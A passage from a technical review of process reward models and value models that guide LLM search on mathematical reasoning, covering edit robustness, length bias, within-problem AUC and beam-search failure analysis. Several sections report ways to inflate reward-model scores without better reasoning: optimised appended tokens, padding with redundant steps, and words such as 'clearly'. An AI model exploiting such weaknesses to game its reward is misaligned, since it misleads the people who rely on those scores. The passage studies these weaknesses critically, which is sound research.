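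The models that scored the next description before its calculation hardly helped on MATH. Ma and colleagues infer that reward models are poor at judging logic expressed in words. But a description also contains less evidence about the outcome, since the calculation can still be wrong. On GSM8K, the Qwen2-based version gained 3.3 points, about as much as the version given only the newest expression.

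### Eight edits to two PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues made the most systematic edits. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and then to check that each rewrite made the intended change. Four of the edits preserve the meaning, while the other four change or remove the question, or add a false assumption to a step.

They scored the results with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. They used Skywork's score at the last step, because Skywork estimates the chance of success, and Qwen's lowest step score, because Qwen is designed to detect the first error. The table gives the mean ΔR, with the standard deviation in brackets.

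| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Swap the question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
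| Delete the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rephrasing and changes in wordiness moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, but shifts this small can still change which candidate a planner picks when the scores are close. Suppose wording adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.06 to each of two candidates' scores, which would otherwise differ by 0.05. The order then reverses 28% of the time.

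Tiwari and colleagues' description of their swapped-question results contradicts their summary statistics. They write that Skywork reliably penalises a mismatched question, with most of the changes near −0.8, while Qwen's scores largely fail to reflect the mismatch. But the average fall is larger for Qwen, and with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of Skywork's scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Skywork's figures for swapping the question are also identical to its figures for deleting it, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The selection results from Xu and colleagues support the claim that the larger Skywork model uses the question, but they didn't test Qwen. The claim that Qwen is largely insensitive to mismatched questions therefore rests on one plot, which the same paper's table contradicts.

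The two models differ more on the false assumptions, but this may have little to do with their quality. In the paper's example, the edit inserts an unsupported assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 and leaves the original step unchanged. A model that judges steps should lower its score, while one that predicts success should barely change its score if the final answer is still correct. Qwen's drop of 0.78 and Skywork's drop of 0.15 are roughly what you would expect given their different targets.

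Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs mainly detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. The edits alone don't support so strong a claim, since changing the question's numbers left the solution just as fluent but still lowered Qwen's score by 0.85. Their other evidence comes from tests that try to raise the score, including one that trains a policy to do so. Adding 100 optimised tokens to eight solutions to unseen competition problems raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from 0.305 to 0.924. In the same test, the average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 for the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for Qwen's PRM.

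Other PRMs are more sensitive to presentation. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions and scored them with five PRMs. One edit reorders the steps but keeps each step after those it depends on. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* was the most sensitive to this edit. Its scores rose by more than 10% in 32.8% of the solutions, and the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Human annotators judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, and Shihab and colleagues say they filtered out such cases. They also added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition", and report that these distorted the scores too.

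### The dispute over length

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these PRMs are largely free of the length bias that earlier researchers found in outcome reward models. But Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, call length bias pervasive in existing PRMs.

Zheng and colleagues took solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, and lengthened the steps by either repeating a step's text or asking a DeepSeek model to write it at greater length. They told the model to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes uncorrected. In a manual check of 300 rewritten pairs, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The same PRM scored both versions, and the paper reports that the longer steps consistently got higher scores. The evidence is a pair of plots showing score against length before and after the DeepSeek rewrite. The paper doesn't give the average increase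 in score, and neither the caption nor the accompanying text identifies the PRM.

A causal graph in the paper sets out what has gone wrong. The text of a step, S, determines both its length L and its correctness C. The PRM's prediction P should depend on the text only through correctness, along the path S → C → P. Length bias is a second path, S → L → P. A fifth variable, N, covers other influences such as fluency, which Zheng and colleagues consider comparatively minor. They define the part of the prediction that doesn't come from length as:

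P(c, n, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ)

The first term is the prediction for the actual step. The second is the prediction for an imaginary step of the same length whose correctness signal and other influences are set to a neutral reference level. Nobody can write such a step, so the paper's correction, which uses this formula, has to approximate it.

The graph describes a PRM that judges correctness. It has no variable for the policy that will continue the solution, or for the difficulty of the problem, which can make length predict success. The graph also shows a weakness in the experiment. A DeepSeek rewrite may change a step's fluency and explicitness along with its length, so a higher score could come through N as well as L. Repeating a step avoids new wording but produces text that a policy would seldom write.

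Shihab and colleagues lengthened solutions differently, by inserting steps that restate or check existing ones. The annotators found the reasoning intact in 96.4% of a sample of these solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most affected of the five PRMs, and its scores rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions. Tiwari and colleagues found that wordiness had almost no effect on the same model.

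| Study | How it lengthened the text | Score it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Longer steps, same number | Individual steps | Higher scores, no average given |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Wordier steps | Lowest step (Qwen), last step (Skywork) | Average change of −0.01 and −0.03 |
| Shihab and colleagues | Extra redundant steps | Whole solution | Qwen up by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions |

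The way a solution's score combines its step scores could account for much of the disagreement. If the score is the average over k steps, with mean r̄, then inserting m steps with a mean score of r_ins changes it by:

m / (k + m) × (r_ins − r̄)

Shihab and colleagues use this formula to explain why padding can raise a score. Suppose a solution has six steps with an average score of 0.70, and someone adds three restatements that score 0.95 each. The average rises by 3/9 × 0.25 = 0.083, or 12%, even if the PRM scores the original steps as before. The lowest step score, which Tiwari and colleagues used for Qwen, wouldn't change. But it also wouldn't change if padding raised the score of every step except the weakest.

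The two studies also use different thresholds. A relative rise of 10% is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and much less for a low score. A change from 0.20 to 0.23 counts as inflation in one study and as near-invariance in the other. Low scores are probably common in the data of Shihab and colleagues, who deliberately put errors into half of their solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues' filtering may also have made the PRMs look more stable than they are. They manually reviewed only pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5, and removed those with confounding factors. Pairs with equally flawed edits but smaller score changes stayed in the data. This filtering removes some of the largest score changes, but it is unlikely to hide a consistent, moderate upward shift.

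Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by having it choose among 16 solutions on MATH500, half of them lengthened versions. Its choices averaged 595 tokens, compared with 331 when they applied their correction. But part of the correction is an explicit penalty on length, so it would shorten the choices even if the PRM had no bias.

The studies therefore support the claim that padding can raise a solution's score when the score averages over steps, but they don't establish either a general length bias or a general immunity to length. Beam search compares the newest step scores, so the most relevant figure for it is Skywork's average change of −0.03. This suggests that wordiness gives no advantage with that PRM, at least at the end of a solution. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Qwen's individual step scores, which could directly conflict with the findings of Zheng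 and colleagues.

A preference for longer steps is compatible with a preference for fewer steps. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, greedy search tended to produce solutions with fewer steps, although the tree search that produced the training data didn't explicitly reward brevity. They suspect the tree search hadn't exploited its results enough, but didn't test this.

### When an edit changes the chance of success

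All of these comparisons assume that the researcher knows how the score ought to respond. For a model that judges whether steps are correct, a person can check that an edit has left the reasoning intact. For a value model, the right response also depends on the policy, which will read the edited text and continue from it. The error caused by an edit is:

(R(edited) − R(original)) − (V(edited) − V(original))

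where V is the prefix value. The second bracket can differ from zero even if the edit preserves the meaning. A wordier step may spell out an intermediate result that the policy would otherwise get wrong, while a repeated step may lead it to repeat itself again. If lengthening a prefix raises its score from 0.60 to 0.70 and also raises the policy's success rate from 60% to 70%, the model has made no error.

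This matters less for finished solutions. Once a solution states its final answer, changing the style can't affect whether that answer is right, so the second bracket is zero. The style edits by Tiwari and colleagues are therefore a fair test of Skywork's score at the last step, but they don't show how the model scores a partial solution that hasn't reached an answer. A planner makes most of its choices at that stage, when the text contains less direct evidence of success and the model may rely more on style.

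Testing an edit to an unfinished prefix requires fresh rollouts from both the original and the edited version. Xu et al., Zheng et al. and Tiwari et al. report no such rollouts. Shihab et al. define their edits as leaving correctness unchanged, and their annotators checked the answer and the reasoning, not what a policy would write next. Ma et al. used rollouts to label the original steps, but they changed the reward model's input, not the policy's text.

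The missing test would not take much compute, because the question is usually whether a type of edit misleads the model on average. With 500 pairs of prefixes and eight rollouts from each version, 8,000 in all, the standard error of the average change in value is about 0.011, which is small enough to tell a real improvement of 5 percentage points from none. Eight rollouts per version are far too few to judge a single edit, since the difference between two success rates near 0.5 then has a standard error of 0.25.

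The rollouts would have to come from the policy that the planner guides. The edits should also resemble text that this policy writes, because the planner scores nothing else. A large error on duplicated sentences, for example, would matter little if the policy never duplicates sentences. Shihab and colleagues address part of this problem by including neutral filler and random reordering as controls, which help separate a specific weakness from poor performance on unusual text in general.

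## Detecting it by comparing continuations of the same problem

An edited solution may be one that the policy would never write. Comparing solutions that the policy did write for the same problem avoids this. If a value model scores the correct solutions above the incorrect ones, the problem's difficulty can't explain the result, because it is the same for both.

Most published accuracy figures pool solutions to many problems rather than comparing continuations of the same one. A score can do well on a pooled test and still be useless to a planner, or even harmful.

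### Pooled and within-problem accuracy

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct solution has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The within-problem AUC is the same probability when both solutions are to the same problem.

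The pooled AUC and the within-problem AUC can differ widely for the feature F from the earlier example, which is more common on easy problems but has no effect on success. F appears in 69% of the successful prefixes and 27% of the failed ones, so using F alone as the score gives a pooled AUC of 0.5 + (0.69 − 0.27) / 2 = 0.71. Within any one problem, F is equally common among successes and failures, so the AUC is 0.50. In the version where F lowers the success rate on hard problems, the pooled AUC is still 0.69, but the AUC within a hard problem is 0.44, worse than chance.

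Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs whose two solutions answer the same problem. If all problems have the same success rate and number of solutions, λ is 1 divided by the number of problems. Unequal success rates make it smaller. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the comparisons that matter to a planner make up at most 0.2% of the pooled figure.

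Real data show the same imbalance. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests whether the certainty of a model's token predictions indicates a correct answer. On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. One certainty measure had an AUC of 0.801 on those pairs, 0.583 on pairs from the same question, and 0.799 on all pairs combined.

With one solution per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUC contains no within-problem comparisons. Bulut reconstructed a published early-prediction result that had this design and used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. After four tokens of reasoning, the reconstructed probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, close to the original result, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496.

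Researchers average the within-problem figure in different ways. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) computes an AUC for each problem and weights every problem equally. Weighting every pair equally instead gives more weight to problems with many successes and many failures. Both methods exclude problems whose sampled solutions all succeed or all fail, so very hard problems contribute little to the result. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both the pooled and within-problem figures, and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole problems, since solutions to the same problem aren't independent.

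AUC weights every misordered pair equally, but some mistakes harm a planner's choice much more than others. Regret measures this harm as the value of the best available candidate minus the value of the candidate with the highest score. Suppose three candidates have values of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.39. A score that swaps the last two has zero regret, while one that swaps the first two has a regret of 0.40, even though each misorders only one pair.

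### What the question alone predicts

A predictor that receives only the question gives every solution to a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5, but its pooled AUC can be high. A value model's pooled AUC is evidence that the model uses the solution only if it is higher than the question-only predictor's pooled AUC.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured how well success can be predicted before the policy writes any reasoning. They trained linear probes on the policy's activations at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they trained one predictor on the question's words, weighted by how distinctive each word is, and another on the question's length. The table gives AUCs averaged over three mathematics datasets. For the Qwen models, the target is whether a single answer is correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from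 OpenAI, it is whether the most common of five answers is correct.

| Policy | Success rate (%) | Activation probe | Words of the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
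| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

A value model with a pooled AUC of 0.80 on answers from the smallest policy would thus do no better than a probe with no access to the answer. This baseline weakens as GPT-OSS reasons longer, although a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high reasoning setting. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline again for each policy and reasoning budget.

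Rollouts also suggest that much of the outcome is settled early. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran 50 rollouts from each step of solutions by Qwen3 models. In some responses, the chance of a correct answer was clearly above one half from the first step onwards. The share of such responses rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, and from 24% to 61% when the smallest used its longer "thinking" mode. Gains from size and from thinking came mainly from these responses, and much less from solutions that recovered partway through.

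Bulut tested whether early reasoning helps predict success beyond what the question already provides. A baseline using a human difficulty rating, the topic, five simple statistics of the problem text and the identity of the model predicted success with an AUC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty and changes in its activations, raised this to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

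The strongest question-only predictor would be the policy's true success rate on the problem. A common substitute is the success rate of the sampled solutions other than the one being scored. This works for a pooled comparison but fails when comparing solutions to the same problem. If five of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a baseline score of 4/7 and each incorrect one gets 5/7. The baseline then ranks every incorrect solution above every correct one, so its AUC is zero and almost any value model would appear to beat it.

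### Length and position

Solutions to the same problem differ in length, so a predictor that uses only length can score above 0.5 within a problem. A value model has to beat this predictor within a problem as well. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for coding agents, which are language models that fix software by taking actions in sequence. The failure predictors it tests had pooled AUCs of 0.62 to 0.63, not significantly better than run length combined with the model's identity. A score for task difficulty reached 0.92.

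Regression offers another way to control for length. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their own effort, ability, confidence and other qualities from 1 to 10. The regression has this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × prompt length + β₂ × response length + β₃ × rating

If β₃ stays clearly different from zero, the rating predicts success beyond what the two lengths predict. The ratings kept predictive value under this control, and self-rated effort kept the most. This is plausible because the ratings correlated only weakly with length (at most 0.29).

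Controlling for difficulty had a larger effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had a separate language model estimate how hard each question would be for a person and for an AI system. On the harder tasks, effort remained significant in only 6 of the 12 models when the regression included either the estimate for people alone or both estimates. Estimates from one model are a rough control, so some of the remaining association may come from difficulty.

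Several attempts at each problem allow a cleaner regression, with a separate constant for every problem:

log-odds of success = α(problem) + β × score + γ × length

For two attempts at one problem, of which exactly one succeeded, the probability that it was the first is:

1 / (1 + exp(−[β × (score₁ − score₂) + γ × (length₁ − length₂)]))

The problem's constant has cancelled, so nobody needs to estimate its difficulty. If β is close to zero, the score adds nothing to length.

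*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* uses this method, known as conditional logistic regression, to control for which language model produced each run. Model identity alone had a within-task AUC of 0.72, while the failure predictors reached 0.60 to 0.61. Adding the score of a predictor given the whole prefix to model identity changed the AUC by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.002. The predictors had apparently learned to recognise weak models. A planner that guides a single policy doesn't face this confounder directly, but a PRM trained on solutions from several policies could learn the same shortcut.

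Position in the solution can also affect the labels, because rollouts usually have a length limit. Bulut found problems on which a small Ministral model seemed to have a breakthrough partway through, after which most rollouts succeeded. When Bulut raised the limit on further reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work fitted within the original limit. A value model trained on such labels would learn to score later positions higher, even where the reasoning had made no unusual progress.

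### Alternatives that share a prefix

Holding the problem fixed doesn't remove every confounder. In the earlier example of two prefixes of one problem, the word "clearly" has an AUC of 0.68 across both prefixes but only 0.50 among continuations of either one. A planner choosing the next step needs to compare continuations of the same prefix.

*VinePPO* made this comparison in 2024 using critics trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The critics often misestimated the values of intermediate states and barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps. With value estimates from fresh rollouts instead, the policy reached a higher peak accuracy in fewer updates and less total time, though each round of training was generally slower. These critics scored a prefix in one pass, so the result may not hold for newer ones that write out an analysis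 first.

Du and colleagues later found some evidence that a language model can tell from the text which steps had a large effect. They measured a step's effect by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of reaching the solution's own final answer, right or wrong. This controls for the problem's difficulty. In one geometry solution, two steps begin with almost the same remark about a possible mistake. The first left the chance unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% by uncovering a sign error.

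Capable models acting as judges beat a baseline that used only how common such steps were, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the rollouts allowed. A critic fine-tuned for the task came close to that best score on solutions with a wrong answer, but recovered only a small part of the available signal on solutions with a correct answer. The text may therefore be more useful for finding where a solution goes wrong than for finding the step that secures a right answer.

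Early signals of failure are weak in agent runs. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that read the run so far had a within-task AUC of 0.517 after two turns and 0.543 after five. A difficulty measure that ignored the run had a pooled AUC of 0.945.

### A test with 128 rollouts per candidate

The most detailed test of candidates that share a prefix comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. The candidates are single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. For the main dataset, Yang and colleagues took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in two to six of eight attempts. They cut one solution to each problem at a point where the model's probabilities for the next token were unusually spread out. They used every token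 with a probability of at least 1% as a candidate, for a total of 2,715, or about five per prefix. The model then completed the solution 128 times from each candidate.

The target for a candidate t after a prefix x is its value relative to the alternatives:

Δv(x, t) = v(x, t) − average of v over all candidates at x

Centring the values within each prefix removes problem difficulty from both the training labels and the test. The average label is then zero on every problem, so a probe can't lower its error by detecting which problems are easy.

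The differences are small enough that noise might explain them. The best and worst candidates at a prefix differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, while the standard error of one estimate can be as high as √(0.25 / 128) = 4.4 points. Yang and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if all candidates at a prefix had the same value, using the same numbers of candidates and rollouts as in the real data. The estimates varied less in all 5,000 simulations than in the real data, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.0002).

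That test shows that some candidates differ in value, but not that the typical gap is close to 7.3 points. Suppose five candidates had the same value, about 0.13 or 0.87, so that each estimate had a standard error of 3 points. The highest and lowest estimates would still differ by about 7 points on average, and random selection would appear to have a regret of about 3.5 points even though all five candidates were equally good.

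For their main accuracy measure, Yang and colleagues kept only the 729 pairs, from 199 prefixes, whose estimated values differed by at least 8 points. They calculate a median probability of 97% that the candidate with the higher estimate is truly better. But the calculation treats the two values as unrelated beforehand, and candidates that share a prefix tend to have similar values. Two candidates that both have a true value of 0.5 would get estimates at least 8 points apart about 19% of the time. Some of the pairs are therefore probably in the wrong order, which would lower even a perfect probe's measured accuracy.

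The probes predict relative value from a few activation dimensions at the candidate token. Yang and colleagues compared them with the model's own probability for the token and with a probe trained on the token's embedding, which identifies the token but contains nothing about the prefix. They scored all probes on problems left out of training. The table shows the best probe on the outputs of the multilayer perceptron, a component of each layer, for three models.

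| Score | Qwen3-1.7B: AUC (%) | Regret (points) | Qwen3-8B: AUC (%) | Regret (points) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUC (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 3.55 | 50.0 | 3.86 | 50.0 | 4.90 |
| Token probability | 50.9 | 3.46 | 48.2 | 4.12 | 50.9 | 5.09 |
| Token embedding | 52.2 | 3.40 | 55.1 | 3.93 | 52.6 | 5.04 |
| Activation probe | 58.7 | 3.23 | 62.0 | 3.56 | 62.3 | 4.59 |

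The policy's token probability is almost useless for choosing among plausible candidates, and in the two larger models it had higher regret than random choice. The activation probes did better on both measures, but the practical gain was small. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's choice was about a third of a point better than a random one.

These figures also somewhat favor the probes. Each is the best result from a search over layers and numbers of dimensions, which for Qwen3-1.7B covered 224 combinations (28 layers and eight numbers of dimensions). The search for the embedding baseline covered only the eight numbers of dimensions. Shuffling the training labels lowered the AUC to about 50% for four of the best combinations, which is evidence against a flaw in the procedure, but this test doesn't measure how much the search raised the result.

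A stricter test fixed the dimensions in advance and applied them to the same 500 problems at new positions, where the model was less uncertain. Of twelve combinations of dimensions and scoring rules, only three had a higher AUC than ranking tokens by probability, which reached 55.2%. All three used the same two dimensions in layer 17. But all twelve combinations had lower regret than random choice.

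Yang and colleagues then let a probe choose tokens during generation. They trained it on 400 of the problems and tested it on the other 100. All methods shared the first 4,000 tokens of a solution. Over the next 4,000, each method could choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions. The researchers then measured the value of the resulting prefix with 128 rollouts.

| Choice at uncertain positions | Rollouts that succeeded (%) | Probe's lead in points (95% interval) |
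|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.2 | 4.3 (0.6 to 8.3) |
| Most probable token | 50.6 | 4.0 (0.6 to 7.6) |
| Random plausible token | 51.8 | 2.7 (−0.8 to 6.2) |
| Probe's top choice | 54.5 | – |

The comparison with random plausible tokens is the most informative, because both methods intervene at uncertain positions but only one uses the probe. The interval for the difference between them includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the probe's ranking caused the gain. With a limit of eight interventions, the probe did slightly worse than choosing tokens at random or choosing the most probable ones.

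A smaller concern is that Yang and colleagues chose the probe's layer and number of dimensions using results from all 500 problems, including the 100 test problems. They used only the 400 training problems to select which dimensions to use and to fit the probe. However, 61 of the test problems had contributed no pairs to the AUC that guided the choice of layer and number of dimensions, and on those 61 the probe led ordinary sampling by 4.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.5.

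### When the ranking follows timing

Comparing solutions to the same problem can show that a score ranks them correctly, but not which feature produces the ranking. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a type of language model that runs its activations through the same layers several times. A probe on those activations scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of pairs from the same question, which difficulty can't explain. But in one of the paper's two sets, the correct solution stated its final answer later in 78% of the 237 pairs, so a rule that favoured late answers would have done about as well as the probe. A planner that followed this rule could select continuations that merely delay the answer.

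Two remedies are to compare only pairs that state their answers at about the same point, and to add answer position to the conditional regression. Both require someone to have thought of the feature and measured it. Yang and colleagues' embedding baseline does this for token identity, which accounts for little of the probes' accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B and somewhat more on Qwen3-8B. Their layer 9 probe selected dimension 432 in 45 of 50 training runs, always with the same sign, but that doesn't show what the dimension responds to. Finding out would take controlled edits to the text, checked with new rollouts.

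## What happens when search follows the estimate

A value model that ranks continuations only slightly better than chance can help or hurt a planner, depending on the errors in its scores. The errors matter because the planner picks the highest-scoring continuations from a large pool at every step.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a planner has eight candidate next steps, all with a true value of 0.50, and the value model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the eight scores will average 0.64. With 64 candidates, it will average 0.73. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest one is usually too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, credit Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz with identifying the same bias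 in reinforcement learning in 1993.

An inflated score isn't the same thing as a bad choice. Let the true values vary too, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.50, and let values and errors be independent and normally distributed. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true values, σ for that of the errors, and m for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.42 for N = 8 and 2.34 for N = 64). Then:

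expected true value of the choice = 0.50 + m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

expected overestimate = m × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With eight candidates, the chosen step has an average score of 0.66 and an average true value of 0.53. With 64 candidates, the average score rises to 0.76 and the average true value to 0.55, so the chosen step is slightly better but the overestimate grows from 0.13 to 0.21.

Purely random error therefore can't make search less accurate than no search, though the search may waste compute. The value of a prefix is the average value of the next steps the policy might write, so a planner that on average does at least as well as a random pick among those steps never lowers the chance of success.

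Dalal and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion. In their model, one candidate is correct and beats the other n − 1 in quality by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from its error. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

They expect search beyond n̂ to degrade performance, though they also call n̂ a conservative limit. But n̂ is the pool size at which the best wrong score equals the correct one on average, and search can still be useful there. If Δ = σ, n̂ is only 2.6, yet with four candidates the correct one gets the highest score 55% of the time, while a random pick is correct 25% of the time. A random pick also becomes less likely to be correct as the pool grows, because the model adds only wrong candidates.

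The experiment used three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. A beam of width k generated k² candidates at each step, with k up to 4. One scorer was the policy's own perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the policy. The other was the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
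|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The two drops under perplexity may be chance, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If they are real, independent errors of equal size can't explain them. Predictable text would have to be wrong more often than the alternatives, so the error would be tied to a feature. Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that a single sample got right and the wide search got wrong. The wide search's solution had the better score every time. This is weak evidence that the scores misled the search, because a search that selects by score will usually end with a better score either way. With the PRM, accuracy was highest at width 4 for all three policies, so the experiment doesn't show where a wider search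 would stop helping.

### An error that the policy can repeat

Using more rollouts per label reduces random error, but FuzzyBear showed that it does not reduce an error tied to a feature that actually accompanies success in the sample.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this contrast for a search that uses no value model. The search ranks prefixes by their probability under the policy, which it estimates by sampling. If the correct path is clearly more probable than its rivals at every length, a modified beam search keeps it with high probability, given enough samples. The paper also constructs a case where this condition fails and a beam of width 1 drops the correct path at least three times in four, however many samples it takes.

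A tiny error tied to a feature can still matter if it recurs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy writes a string by choosing a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and the string is correct if it contains no c. The value estimate is exact, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the newest letter is an a. An algorithm that samples each letter in proportion to the policy's probability times the estimated value should write a and b equally often, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε) / (2 + ε).

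For ε = 0.1, each letter has a 52.4% chance of being an a, instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, the error adds about 2.4 extra a's, which is less than the random variation of 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, against a variation of 50, so almost every string looks unlike what the algorithm should produce. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the gap between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length, until it nears its maximum.

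Every string in this example is still correct, so the error distorts the output without lowering accuracy. Beam search would distort it more. Because it takes the maximum, it would choose an *a* over otherwise equal candidates whenever one was available, however small ε was.

Accuracy falls when a planner repeatedly selects a feature that does a little harm. Suppose a policy restates the question in 20% of its steps, each restatement cuts the chance of success by 2% of its current level, and the value model scores steps with a restatement slightly higher. Over 20 steps without a planner, restatements lower the success rate by about 8%. A planner that chooses among eight candidates per step picks a restatement 83% of the time, which increases the reduction to 29%. No single choice lowers the success rate by more than 2%, so a test of individual choices, like the one with 128 rollouts per candidate,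 could easily miss the problem. Random errors in the scores would have left restatements at 20% of steps.

An estimate can also be fairly accurate and give no guidance. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the value estimate lags by one step, so each prefix is scored with the true value of the prefix without its newest step. All candidates that extend the same prefix then get the same score, and the guided algorithm produces exactly what the policy would have produced alone.

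### One bad cut is enough

Beam search discards prefixes permanently, so it has to keep at least one viable prefix at every selection. If each selection succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, then all 20 selections succeed 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each selection would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general form of this result. Each step can fail because the policy proposes no viable continuation or because a non-viable one gets the highest score. For a search that keeps one prefix, they bound the probability of the scoring failure from below:

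P(failure) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^w]

Here v is the number of viable candidates, w the number of non-viable ones, σ the standard deviation of the random error, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over a non-viable one before random error, including any systematic bias in the scores. The bound holds for any cutoff λ, so λ can be chosen to make it as tight as possible. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has an error above λ, and the second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to outscore them all.

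If Γ = 2σ and only one candidate is viable, the search goes wrong at least 12% of the time with eight candidates and at least 38% of the time with 64. A beam that keeps several prefixes is safer, because several non-viable candidates would have to overtake the viable one at once. As in the model by Dalal and colleagues, though, going from eight candidates to 64 here adds only non-viable ones. A larger sample from the same policy would usually contain more viable candidates too.

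The 36% is too pessimistic as a general forecast for two reasons. First, errors cluster on hard problems. If selections never fail on half of the problems and succeed 90% of the time on the other half, the first selection still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but 56% of the searches get through all 20. Second, the calculation assumes that a search can't recover after a failed selection. Joo and Klabjan count a prefix as viable if any continuation reaches the right answer, and a policy that corrects its mistakes can reach the right answer from many prefixes that contain a mistake. The 36% is most accurate when the policy rarely corrects itself and every step is a hard choice.

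### A ceiling on best-of-N

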